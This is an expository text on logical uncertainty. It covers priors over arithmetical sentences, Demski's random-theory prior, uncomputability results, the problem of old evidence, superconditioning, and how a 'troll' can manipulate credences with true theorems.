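Suppose a prior over the sentences of arithmetic, where the names are the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on, satisfies Gaifman's condition and is certain of the results of simple calculations, such as that 8 is the sum of the primes 3 and 5. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each of its instances has probability 1, so the conjecture must too, even if nobody can ever prove it. If the conjecture is false, one instance has probability 0, and so does the conjecture. Repeating this reasoning for each layer of quantifiers gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one.

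Gaifman and Snir accept this consequence. Arithmetic is the same in all of their worlds, and only the predicates they call empirical, such as H, can vary. Their theory can therefore represent doubt about a coin but not about Goldbach's conjecture.

### Confirming universal hypotheses

Conditioning can never raise a probability of 0. Someone who gives "every toss lands heads" probability 0 will never believe it, however many heads she sees. Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give a consistent sentence probability 0. They prove that, under certain general conditions, the credences of two people who are dogmatic about the same sentences will almost surely converge as evidence accumulates, so their choice of prior matters less. They also prove that making a prior less dogmatic makes it more complex to define.

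Marcus Hutter and three co-authors build on this work in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*. They use higher-order logic, in which variables can range over properties and functions as well as individuals. Given probabilities for some sentences, they ask what probabilities the others should have. They want the answer to agree with deductive logic when the given probabilities are all 0 or 1, and to allow learning from evidence. In particular, they want the probability of a universal hypothesis to tend to 1 as more and more of its instances turn out true.

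They prove that a prior can confirm hypotheses in this way exactly when it satisfies a version of Gaifman's condition and gives a probability above 0 to every sentence that is true in some "separating" world. In a separating world, any two different properties or functions that the language can name differ on something that the language can also name. They call the second requirement the Cournot condition, after the mathematician Antoine Cournot, who held that an event of probability 0, singled out in advance, will not happen.

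The proof that these conditions are enough takes one line. Let U be the hypothesis and I₁, I₂ and so on its instances. U entails all of them, so

P(U | I₁ ∧ … ∧ Iₙ) = P(U) / P(I₁ ∧ … ∧ Iₙ).

By Gaifman's condition, the denominator falls towards P(U) as n grows, so the ratio tends to 1 if P(U) is above 0. For the coin that may have two heads, the ratio is 1/(1 + 2⁻ⁿ), which is 1024/1025 after ten heads.

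Hutter and his co-authors contrast this with a prior in which the colours of ravens are like tosses of a fair coin. After any number of black ravens, this prior still gives a probability of 1/2 that the next one is black and a probability of 1 that some raven is not black. They conclude that anyone constructing a prior has to consider quantified sentences, even if they only want to predict the next raven.

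Gaifman's condition can conflict with the simpler requirement that every consistent sentence have a probability above 0. Suppose a language has only one name, a. The sentence "a is red, but something is not red" is consistent, but a is the only named thing that could be the one that isn't red, so Gaifman's condition requires the sentence to have probability 0. The Cournot condition doesn't require a probability above 0 here, because the sentence is not true in any separating world.

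A prior that meets both conditions exists for any language whose symbols can be listed. To construct one, Hutter and his co-authors list all the sentences that are true in some separating world, choose such a world for each, and give the i-th choice a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true, so the tenth sentence on the list gets at least 1/110.

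The construction shows that such priors exist but doesn't single out a sensible one, because the order of the list and the choice of worlds are arbitrary. It also can't be carried out by a program, because no program can decide in general which sentences belong on the list.

Definite descriptions also cause problems for priors. "The number that is not B" could refer to a number that otherwise has no name, and then the instances for 0, 1, 2, ... would no longer cover every named number. Checking these instances might then fail to confirm a universal hypothesis, so the paper leaves descriptions out of its language.

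### Demski's random theories

Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), considers numbering all the sentences, writing their truth values as a string of 0s and 1s, and predicting the string with a general-purpose method. But such a method takes no account of logic, so even after accepting A it would leave some probability for ¬A. He therefore generates a theory at random while enforcing consistency:

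1. Draw a sentence at random.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences kept so far, and keep it otherwise.
3. Go back to step 1, and continue forever.

Demski's procedure draws sentences by applying the formation rules at random, choosing each connective, quantifier and symbol with a fixed probability. Every sentence therefore has some chance of being drawn, and short ones tend to be drawn more often. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure eventually keeps it.

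We can run the procedure by hand for a language with two atomic sentences, p and q, if we draw only from the five sentences p, ¬p, q, ¬q and (p → q), each with probability 1/5 at every draw. A drawn sentence that contradicts the ones we have kept, or follows from them, does not change the result.

If p comes first, three of the remaining sentences can still determine whether q is true. Either q or (p → q) would make it true, and ¬q would make it false. The procedure therefore ends with p and q both true with probability 2/3, and with only p true with probability 1/3.

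If (p → q) comes first, it rules out only the case where p is true and q is false. The next sentence to make a difference is equally likely to be p, ¬p, q or ¬q. Drawing p makes both p and q true, and drawing ¬q makes both false. Drawing ¬p leaves q equally likely to be true or false, and drawing q does the same for p. The probability that both are true is then 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The other entries follow in the same way.

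| First sentence drawn | Both true | Only p true | Only q true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬p | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| q | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| ¬q | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (p → q) | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Average of the five | 37/120 | 16/120 | 30/120 | 37/120 |

Adding up the bottom row gives p a probability of 53/120, or about 0.44, and q a probability of 67/120, or about 0.56. The sentence (p → q) gets 104/120, or about 0.87. If we had left it out of the draws, all four outcomes would have had probability 1/4, and its probability would have been 0.75. It is higher only because the procedure can draw the sentence directly. In the full version, sentences that are drawn more often gain more, so the prior depends on the choice of symbols and grammar.

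Demski proves that his prior obeys the probability axioms. The procedure never keeps a refutable sentence, and it is certain to keep every provable one eventually, because a provable sentence never contradicts the sentences already kept. If it keeps A, and A entails B, it can't keep anything that contradicts B, so it will eventually keep B too. For every sentence, it eventually keeps either that sentence or its negation, so the kept sentences form a complete, consistent theory. The prior is a probability distribution over such theories.

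Garrabrant and colleagues credit Demski with the first formal statement of a further requirement, that a prior should give a probability above 0 to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. Demski's procedure meets this requirement even for theories with infinitely many axioms, such as Peano arithmetic. Stephen Kleene showed in 1952 that, with some extra predicates, a single sentence can entail all the axioms of such a theory. Demski's language has infinitely many predicates, so his procedure has some chance of drawing such a sentence first and therefore keeping all the axioms.

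The procedure can also start from the axioms of arithmetic. Every digit of π then gets its correct value with probability 1, because the axioms determine it. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because the next draw could be either the sentence or its negation. Unlike a prior that satisfies Gaifman's condition, Demski's prior can therefore give an unprovable truth a probability below 1.

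*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version that draws random programs instead of sentences. Since a program can list infinitely many sentences, a single draw can add a whole theory. The hope was that this version would predict empirical data as well as Solomonoff induction, a general method that weighs all computable patterns. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it does not, but the argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged hole at the end.

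### Why no program can compute such a prior

Suppose a prior obeys the probability axioms and gives probability 1 to every theorem of a consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic. Then the prior is uncomputable, meaning that no program can take any sentence and any margin of error and always halt with a number within that margin of the sentence's probability.

The proof assumes such a program exists and derives a contradiction. If A is refutable, ¬A is a theorem, so P(A) = 1 − P(¬A) = 0. We run the program to approximate P(A) with an error below 1/4. The result will be above 3/4 if A is a theorem and below 1/4 if A is refutable. We can therefore build a sorting program that puts A on the left if the result is above 1/2 and on the right otherwise. This sorting program halts for every sentence and puts all theorems on the left and all refutable sentences on the right. It may put undecidable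 sentences on either side.

No sorting program of this kind can exist. Kleene's recursion theorem allows us to write a program that makes use of its own text. Let R be a program that does the following:

1. It constructs the arithmetical sentence S that translates "R outputs 0".
2. It runs the sorting program on S.
3. It outputs 1 if S goes on the left, and 0 if S goes on the right.

The sorting program misplaces S whichever side it puts it on. R always halts, because the sorting program does, and basic arithmetic can prove what any halting program outputs. If the sorting program puts S on the left, R outputs 1, so S is refutable and should have gone on the right. If it puts S on the right, R outputs 0, so S is a theorem and should have gone on the left.

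The proof uses only the rule that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so giving up most of the probability axioms does not help. Being less than certain of arithmetic does not help either. Let K be the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory that has finitely many axioms but is strong enough for the proof. If a program could compute a coherent prior P with P(K) > 0, it could also compute P(A | K) = P(A ∧ K)/P(K) for every sentence A. These conditional probabilities would be 1 for every theorem of K, and the proof rules this out.

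A computable coherent prior for the language of arithmetic must therefore give K probability 0. One such prior gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true in a world where 0 is the only number and all sums and products are 0. It is computable because a program can check any sentence in a world with one object. But basic arithmetic is false in that world, so the prior gives it probability 0.

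### Converging without knowing when to stop

A program may still be able to approach a prior that it can't compute. Demski estimates the prior probability of a sentence A by running his procedure repeatedly, ending each run when it draws A or ¬A. During a run, the program searches for contradictions among the sentences it has kept, and removes a sentence whenever it finds a contradiction. Each run gets more search time than the last. Every contradiction has a finite proof, so the chance of missing one falls towards 0, and the proportion of runs that end with A tends to A's prior probability.

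Such a prior is computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell in general how close they are. For a simpler example, suppose we guess that a program will run forever, and change the guess if it halts. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program, but we can't tell in general whether it is final.

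| Kind of prior | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Halt with a value within any margin requested | Certainty that 0 is the only number |
| Computable in the limit | Produce estimates that converge, without showing when they are close | Demski's prior |
| Neither | No program's estimates converge to the right value for every sentence | Any prior that is certain of simple calculations and satisfies Gaifman's condition for the natural numbers |

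The last example follows from Tarski's theorem. Such a prior gives probability 1 to every true arithmetical sentence and 0 to every false one. If a program's estimates converged to these values, truth could be defined within arithmetic, with the true sentences being those whose estimates eventually stay above 1/2, which the theorem rules out.

*New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announces a stronger result that Will Sawin and Abram Demski found at a 2013 MIRI workshop. The result concerns two kinds of arithmetical sentence. A Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, has the form "for every x, C(x)", where a routine calculation can check C for any given number. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that C(x, y)". The twin prime conjecture is one, because it states that for every x there is a larger y such that y and y + 2 are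 both prime.

It seems reasonable to want every true Π₁ sentence to end up with probability 1, since all of its infinitely many instances pass the check. Suppose a program produces estimates P₁(A), P₂(A) and so on for each sentence A, and these converge to P(A). Suppose also that P obeys the probability axioms and gives probability 1 to the theorems of arithmetic and to every true Π₁ sentence. Then, for every ε above 0, some true Π₂ sentence has probability at most ε under P.

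A self-referring sentence, of the kind that Gödel showed how to build, gives a short proof. Let S be the sentence

for every m there is an n > m such that Pₙ(S) < ε.

S is true if the estimates for S fall below ε infinitely often. Each estimate can be computed, so S is a Π₂ sentence.

Suppose that S is false. Then for some m, the estimates for S are never below ε from stage m onwards. For that m, this claim is a true Π₁ sentence, so by assumption it has probability 1. But it entails ¬S, so P(S) = 0, which is impossible because estimates that stay at ε or above can't converge to 0. So S is true, its estimates fall below ε infinitely often, and their limit can't be higher than ε.

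If we replace ε by 1/k and begin S with "for every k and every m", the same argument gives a true Π₂ sentence whose probability is exactly 0. A reasoner with these probabilities would be certain that a true sentence is false, and could never correct this by conditioning.

Anyone who designs a coherent prior for arithmetic therefore has to choose between satisfying Gaifman's condition and making the prior computable in the limit. A prior that satisfies the condition gives probability 1 to all true sentences of both kinds, but no program's estimates converge to it. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's theorem to explain why the proposal by Hutter and his co-authors has no computable approximation. Demski's prior is computable in the limit and never gives probability 0 to a sentence that is consistent with the axioms, so it can't give probability 1 to every true Π₁ sentence. If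 Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it, Demski's prior gives it a probability below 1, even though it gives every instance probability 1.

### An ideal to approach

An uncomputable prior can still serve as a standard for computable methods. One of Garrabrant and colleagues' criteria for good reasoning is that a reasoner's beliefs should approach a coherent limit as she thinks for longer, which they trace to Gaifman's 1964 paper. If a method's probabilities for A and ¬A, which should sum to 1, settled at 0.7 and 0.5, we would know that the method was at fault and that more computing time would not help. A prior also assigns probabilities to sentences that the axioms leave open, which no proof search could settle.

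The standard, however, puts little constraint on the estimates before they converge. Suppose someone uses Demski's approximation to bet on the 10^100th digit of π, and his random grammar begins a sentence with ¬ one time in six. The procedure then draws "the digit is not a 7" one-sixth as often as "the digit is a 7". If the search is too short to find any contradictions, about 6/7 of the runs will end with "the digit is a 7". The same is true for each of the other nine digits, so the ten probabilities add up to about 8.6. The estimates will converge to 1 for the right digit and 0 for the others, but only once the program has time to find the relevant contradictions.

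Garrabrant and colleagues make the same point with a program that takes a number as input. Until she can run the program, a reasoner whose beliefs are coherent in the limit could be certain both that it will output 0 for the input 7 and that it will output 1. They therefore also want beliefs to be approximately coherent at finite times. Someone who can see that two claims exclude each other should give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1, even before she can tell whether either is true.

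## Updating on an observation and updating on a proof

Someone who sees a coin land heads can condition on that observation by dropping the possibilities in which the coin landed tails. Proofs also change people's minds, but a reasoner who obeys the probability axioms has no possibilities left for a proof to rule out.

### Conditioning on a theorem

Suppose a coherent reasoner is certain of some axioms, and T is a theorem that follows from them. Then P(T) = 1, so P(A ∧ T) = P(A) for every sentence A, and

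P(A | T) = P(A ∧ T) / P(T) = P(A).

Learning T leaves all her credences where they were.

She can still learn sentences that her axioms leave open. Yuan gives the example of someone who believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic and later comes to believe that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms can't prove their own consistency if they are consistent, so she could be certain of the axioms and unsure of their consistency. Conditioning then removes the worlds in which the axioms hold but the sentence "the axioms are consistent" is false. Yuan contrasts this with finding out more digits of π, where people change their minds only because they have thought longer and proved more. Conditioning coherent credences can't represent that change.

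*Embedded Agency* describes a reasoner for whom conditioning works well. He is playing a video game and may not know which one, but he can hold every possible game in his head and knows what any sequence of button presses would do in each. He only has to watch the screen and discard the games that don't match what he sees.

### Working out what a hypothesis predicts

Most people are not in this position, and it affects how they learn from observations as well as from proofs. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after observing E as

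P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The factor P(E | H) measures how strongly H predicts E, and someone who hasn't worked out what H implies may not know it.

Suppose a machine runs one of two programs, each with probability 1/2. One prints the 10^100th digit of π, and the other prints a digit chosen at random. The machine prints a 7. The random program had a 1/10 chance of printing a 7. The π program was either certain to print a 7 or certain not to, but someone who gives each candidate digit a probability of 1/10 must also give this program a 1/10 chance of printing a 7. Since she considers a 7 equally likely under either program, her probability for each stays at 1/2.

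Now suppose that someone discovers a shortcut and she computes the digit. If it is a 7, the π program was certain to print what she saw, and its probability rises to

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/10) = 10/11.

If it is any other digit, the probability falls to 0. The printed 7 was no evidence either way when she saw it, but it became strong evidence later, even though she had observed nothing new. A coherent reasoner never takes the second step, because she uses the right value of P(E | H) from the start.

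### Mercury's orbit

In 1980, the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out an important case of this kind in the history of science. The point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the sun, its perihelion, shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades when Einstein found in 1915 that his general theory of relativity accounts for it. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *The Problem of Old Evidence*, most physicists think this gave the theory substantial support, perhaps more than the 1919 solar eclipse observations did.

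Let H be Einstein's theory and E the shift of the perihelion. By 1915 E was old evidence, so P(E) was 1 or very close to it. If P(E) = 1, then P(H | E) = P(H), and the shift gives the theory no support. A little doubt about the astronomy makes almost no difference. If H entails E and P(E) = 0.99, then P(H | E) = P(H)/0.99, which raises a credence of 0.30 to about 0.303.

In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014), Sprenger follows Ellery Eells in separating two puzzles. The dynamic puzzle is why Einstein became more confident in general relativity when he discovered that it explained the shift in Mercury's perihelion. The static puzzle is why the shift still counts as evidence for the theory to a physicist who has long known about both the shift and the explanation.

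Colin Howson answered the static puzzle by asking how much E would raise the physicist's credence in H if she didn't already know E. This is natural for a series of coin tosses, where it is easy to imagine not having seen the results. Sprenger is sympathetic to the approach but finds it hard to carry out for Mercury. E is connected to other things the physicist knows, some of which may entail it, so removing E alone is not enough. Going back to a time before she believed E may not work either, because her belief could have grown gradually, and perhaps nobody would have thought of the theory without E.

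David Christensen proposed measuring support by P(H | E) − P(H | ¬E) instead. When H entails E, the second term is 0, so with the numbers above the support is about 0.303, however well known E is. But if P(E) is exactly 1, the second term requires dividing by 0.

### Garber's extra sentence

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) proposes, in response to the dynamic puzzle, that Einstein did learn something new, namely that H entails E. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this all along. Garber therefore adds "H entails E" to the language as a further sentence, R, and treats it as having no internal structure. The reasoner can be uncertain of R even if it is a logical truth. The only requirement is that, given H and R, she must be certain of E.

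R says more than the conditional (H → E). Someone who is certain of E is already certain of (H → E), because a conditional with a true second part is true. As Pettigrew puts it in terms of worlds, learning the conditional removes only the worlds where H is true and E is false, and these already had credence 0. Four possibilities remain, and R can divide them differently for different people. The numbers in this table are invented:

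| Possibility (E is certain) | First physicist | Second physicist |
|---|---|---|
| H true, R true | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| H true, R false | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| H false, R true | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| H false, R false | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Credence in H before learning R | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Credence in H after learning R | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Garber proved that infinitely many probability assignments make E certain and have R confirm H, as it does for the first physicist. But the second physicist also satisfies his requirement, and she becomes less confident in Einstein's theory when she learns that it entails a fact everyone already knows. The theorem shows that such learning can confirm a hypothesis, but not when it should. Sprenger makes the same criticism.

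Richard Jeffrey tried to fill this gap in the same year. Let N be the sentence "H entails ¬E". Jeffrey's main assumption is that learning that H settles the question of E, one way or the other, would not make H less probable:

P(H | R ∨ N) ≥ P(H).

Since E is certain, H and N can't both be true. Any probability that H has within (R ∨ N) must therefore lie within R. If R and N exclude each other, it follows that

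P(H | R) ≥ P(H) × (P(R) + P(N)) / P(R),

which is greater than P(H) as long as N has some probability.

John Earman noticed that the assumption has an odd consequence when R and N start out equally probable. The fraction then equals 2, so learning R must at least double the credence in H, which is impossible if H was already more than 50% probable. The second physicist also violates the assumption if she gives N any positive credence up to 0.2 and thinks that H and N exclude each other.

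Jeffrey defended the assumption with a story about Newton, who was convinced that his theory of gravitation was relevant to the tides before he knew what it implied about them. Sprenger replies that this gave Newton a good reason to work on the theory, but no reason to think it true. Karl Popper even argued that theories that make more predictions are less probable, since they can be wrong in more ways.

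Earman considered two replacements for the assumption. The first is that H is more probable given R than given that H implies neither E nor not-E. Sprenger thinks this comes too close to assuming what needs proof. The second is that the physicist is certain from the outset that H implies either E or not-E. Earman thought this was false of Einstein, whose paper on Mercury offered no proof that he had found the only solution of his equations that met the relevant conditions.

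Sprenger's own proposal combines Garber's extra sentence with Howson's idea of setting the old evidence aside. Suppose that a physicist has a credence of 0.30 in H and, leaving aside what she knows about Mercury, would expect E with probability 0.20 whether or not H is true. Taking E into account then leaves H at 0.30. If she learns that H entails E, and this changes neither her initial credence in H nor how probable E would be if H were false, the result is

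0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) ≈ 0.68.

This agrees with the physicists' judgement and has the same form as the calculation with the two programs. One objection is that Einstein already knew about Mercury. The dynamic puzzle is about how the discovery affected someone with that knowledge, but the calculation describes someone without it.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015) relax other parts of Garber's account in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* by dropping some of the standard assumptions. Their version and Sprenger's also cover hypotheses that explain the evidence without entailing it. Kinney (2019) argues in *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that these more general solutions are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach and maintains that classical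 Bayesianism can solve the problem. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, focus on competing explanations instead of entailment. In their account, a hypothesis gains support as people become more confident that nothing else could account for the known evidence.

Anyone can construct a theory to fit the data, so entailment alone can't be what matters. *Problem of Old Evidence*, a page on LessWrong, imagines a Dr. Bad who has done this for Mercury's orbit. Dr. Bad knows from the start that his theory entails E, so on Garber's account he has nothing to learn and gains no confidence. Other people might be impressed if they didn't know how he arrived at the theory. One safeguard is to count only predictions made in advance, but this would also discard Einstein's success with Mercury. The other is to give complicated theories low prior probabilities. A theory rigged to yield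 the right orbit would need a long description, whereas Einstein's equations are too short to have the orbit built into them.

### Removing possibilities directly

Garber's method requires the reasoner to have a credence in R before she learns it. Pettigrew recommends ordinary conditioning when the reasoner has such a credence, as when a student unsure of Peirce's law hears from her tutor that it is a logical truth. But unlike Ann and Beth, the reasoner in his earlier example of A, B and C had no credence in what she learned.

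Pettigrew's rule for cases like hers, called superconditioning, applies to a person's present credences together with her plan for revising them. It requires that one can attach a weight to each world that is still personally possible for her, so that:

- the weights are not negative and add up to 1;
- her present credence in each sentence is the total weight of the worlds in which it is true;
- her planned credences after each thing she might learn come from removing the excluded worlds and scaling up the remaining weights until they again add up to 1.

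The weights need not be credences that she actually has. They only have to exist.

In Pettigrew's example, the reasoner has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in (A ∨ B). She knows that the third sentence is the disjunction of the other two but has no credence in (A ∧ B). She is about to complete a truth table that will show her whether A and B are both true.

| World | Weight now | Weight after learning that A and B are not both true |
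|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

If she learns that A and B are not both true, her credences should become 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in (A ∨ B). If she learns that they are both true, all three should become 1.

Her three credences determine the weights, so she has no choice under the rule here. For instance, the weight of the first world must be 1/4 + 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/6. With less information, the rule allows more options. Someone who starts with a credence of 1/2 in each of three sentences, and knows of no connection between them, may plan to revise as either Ann or Beth does.

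Pettigrew proves that a person's credences and plan are safe from a Dutch book spread over the two times exactly when they satisfy the rule. Suppose the reasoner in his example plans to keep her credence in A at 1/4, instead of lowering it to 1/10, if she learns that A and B are not both true. An opponent can then make three trades, with tickets that pay 1 dollar each:

1. Before the truth table is complete, he buys a ticket on (A ∨ B) from her and sells her one on B. This costs him 8⅓ cents on balance and will bring him a dollar if only A is true.
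2. At the same time he buys a quarter of a ticket on A and a quarter of a ticket on B, and sells her a quarter of a ticket on (A ∨ B). This costs him 4⅙ cents and will bring him 25 cents if A and B are both true.
3. If the table shows that they are not both true, he sells her a ticket on A for 25 cents.

He has spent 12.5 cents by the end of the second trade. If A and B are both true, he collects 25 cents. Otherwise, he gets 25 cents for the third ticket, and the first trade covers whatever he owes on it. So he gains 12.5 cents in every world she considers possible.

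Pettigrew derives the same rule from accuracy, by adding up the errors of a person's credences before and after learning. Two other well-known arguments for conditioning don't apply here, because they depend on which plan looks best by the person's present credences, and she has no credences in the individual worlds.

The rule was invented for problems outside logic. Jeffrey had studied cases where no sentence a person has considered captures what she sees. Bas van Fraassen showed that, under certain conditions, we can treat such an experience as learning a sentence to which she had given no credence.

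### Misleading with true theorems

A person who conditions on theorems can go badly wrong even if all of them are true. Let φ be an open conjecture with credence 1/2. A colleague announces that he has proved (φ → ψ), where ψ is another sentence with credence 1/2, and she regards φ and ψ as independent. The news removes the case where φ is true and ψ is false:

| Case | Before | After learning (φ → ψ) |
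|---|---|---|
| φ true, ψ true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| φ true, ψ false | 1/4 | 0 |
| φ false, ψ true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| φ false, ψ false | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Her credence in φ falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the odds of φ halve from 1:1 to 1:2. If he then proves that φ implies another sentence, which also has probability 1/2 given φ and is independent of everything so far, the odds halve again and her credence falls to 1/5. A third such proof lowers it to 1/9, and after ten proofs in all it is 1/1025.

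When a proof reaches an implausible conclusion, it is often right to become less confident in its premises. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* mentions the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size as the original. The proof uses set theory's axiom of choice, and someone who learns about it may reasonably become less confident in that axiom.

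But the colleague may have chosen each ψ because he could prove it by itself. Then (φ → ψ) is true whether or not φ is, and his ten theorems have no bearing on the conjecture. The trick works only if he doesn't announce that ψ is a theorem, because that would eliminate the last row of the table and return her credence in φ to 1/2.

Demski shows that such a colleague, whom he calls a troll, can always find another theorem to use. The result, which he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, applies to any reasoner whose credences are computable, obey the probability axioms for propositional logic, and are positive for every theorem of arithmetic. For any sentence φ that she neither fully accepts nor fully rejects, there is a theorem ψ with P(ψ | φ) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given φ, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, since its negation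 is a theorem. A program could then use her credences to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

The troll announces (φ → ψ), which is a theorem because ψ is. Updating on this removes at least half of the probability of φ and none of the probability of ¬φ, so the odds of φ fall by at least half. To raise her credence in φ, he does the same with ¬φ in place of φ. Her new credences satisfy the same conditions as the old ones, so he can continue forever. He can make her nearly certain of φ, then nearly certain of ¬φ, and then reverse again, without lying. If φ is undecidable, her credence may never settle. If φ is provable, he can still keep her credence close to 0 until she sees the proof.

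Conditioning on "the theory proves ψ" instead of on ψ itself allows much the same manipulation, as Demski found after proposing that kind of update himself. In a follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016), he adds that the troll doesn't need theorems that halve the odds, because seven theorems that each lower them by only a tenth would cut them by more than half.

Demski's main concern is that reasoners might mislead themselves even without a troll, since they also choose which proofs to look for next. Someone hoping to refute φ will naturally collect its strange consequences. One reader of his post suggested that the harm would be limited if a proof about ¬φ followed every proof about φ. In the example, her credence would then alternate between 1/2 and 1/3. It would still not converge, and it would stay in this range only as long as the two kinds of proof kept balancing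 each other.

Another suggestion, from a discussion at MIRI, is that she should condition on the fact that her colleague chose to show her (φ → ψ), and not only on its truth. Similarly, someone who sees only blue balls taken from a pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether the person taking them out is picking at random or looking for blue ones. Demski agreed that taking the colleague's choice into account ought to help but had no good way of modelling it.

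Giving up conditioning would also have a drawback. Demski argues that a reasoner who revised her mathematical beliefs in some other way would disapprove in advance of her own future revisions and want to change them. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* (2016), however, he calls his model of a limited reasoner highly questionable, partly because of the result about trolls.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) presents Sam Eisenstat's way to keep conditioning while avoiding the worst of the manipulation. Eisenstat starts with Demski's earlier prior, which draws sentences at random and discards any that contradict those already kept, and makes two changes. First, a sentence now counts as contradicting the others only if truth tables show that it does, so a program can carry out the check and compute the probabilities to any desired accuracy. Second, the reasoner treats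 the random sequence as a model of the order in which she will learn things. When she hears a theorem, she conditions on its being the next sentence in the sequence, not merely on its being true.

The five-sentence example from the previous section shows that this makes a difference. Its procedure drew p, ¬p, q, ¬q and (p → q) with probability 1/5 each, which gave p a prior probability of 53/120, or about 0.44. Conditioning on the truth of (p → q) leaves three outcomes, with weights of 37, 30 and 37, and lowers the probability of p to 37/104, or about 0.356. Conditioning on (p → q) being the first sentence drawn lowers it only to 3/8, or 0.375. The 0.356 figure also includes cases where (p → q) is true because it follows from a sentence drawn earlier, such as ¬p.

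Under Eisenstat's prior, her credence in φ after any number of announcements is the probability that the random process, continuing from the announced sentences, will eventually include φ. If those sentences don't settle φ, the process could draw either φ or ¬φ next. Her credence in φ therefore can't fall below μ(φ), the probability of drawing φ on a single try, or rise above 1 − μ(¬φ). In the small example, no announcements could move her credence in p outside the range from 1/5 to 4/5 without settling p.

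Her credences also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. The limit depends only on which sentences she eventually hears, not on their order. If she eventually hears every theorem of Peano arithmetic, she ends up with a coherent probability distribution over the complete theories that extend it.

The comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018), Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, show how limited this guarantee is. The single-draw probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1, so fewer than a hundred sentences can have one above 0.01. If the process draws a conjecture once in a billion tries, her credence in it may still fall to one in a billion, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless for that conjecture. Only finitely many sentences can have useful protection, and which ones they are depends on the random grammar.

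The reasoner also never learns how her informant chooses what to show her. After a thousand theorems of the form (φ → ψ), she still expects the next one to come from the same fixed distribution as the first. One commenter calls this way of resisting the troll "a bit cheaty". It works because she treats the proofs as a random sample, even when they obviously aren't. The truth-table check is slow too, since the number of cases doubles with each additional unanalysed sentence. And she may give some probability to combinations whose contradictions truth tables can't detect, until someone announces a theorem that excludes them.

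### A calculator's output

Many people get arithmetical beliefs from machines. Suppose someone uses a calculator to find out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. She is 90% sure that the calculator works, and thinks that if it doesn't, it will display "even" or "odd" at random. It displays "even". A second person sees the same display but has already worked out for herself that the digit is even.

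| | Credence that the digit is even | Credence that the calculator works |
|---|---|---|
| First person, before | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| First person, after | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Second person, before | 1 | 0.90 |
| Second person, after | 1 | 0.947 |

The display is an observation about a machine, and both people can condition on it in the usual way. The first person has no independent idea of the digit, so she is as likely to see "even" from a broken machine as from a working one. She therefore learns about arithmetic but not about the calculator. The second person learns only about the calculator. A logically omniscient reasoner is always in the second person's position and could use calculators only to test them.

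Proofs on paper are similar. Someone who reads "even" at the end of three pages of working is observing marks she made, and she may have made a mistake. For a long calculation, she might trust the machine more than herself. Treating every proof as an observation with a certain reliability would let us use Bayes' theorem throughout, but it wouldn't remove logical uncertainty. The first person's calculation starts with a credence of 0.50 that the digit is odd, and if the digit is even, that is a credence in something logically impossible.

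### Whether the two differ in kind

Pettigrew thinks that logical and empirical learning differ only in how they come about, since both rule out worlds the reasoner previously considered possible. People also give credence to falsehoods outside logic, as when they give some credence to both heads and tails after a coin has landed under someone's hand.

One unsuccessful argument on the other side starts from the fact that a false claim about π is a contradiction, and so entails everything. If the digit is even, "the digit is odd" entails that a certain bet will pay a billion dollars, so someone who gives that claim credence 1/2 should apparently value the bet at $500 million or more. The argument fails because she can infer the payout from the claim only after refuting it, and by then her credence in it is 0.

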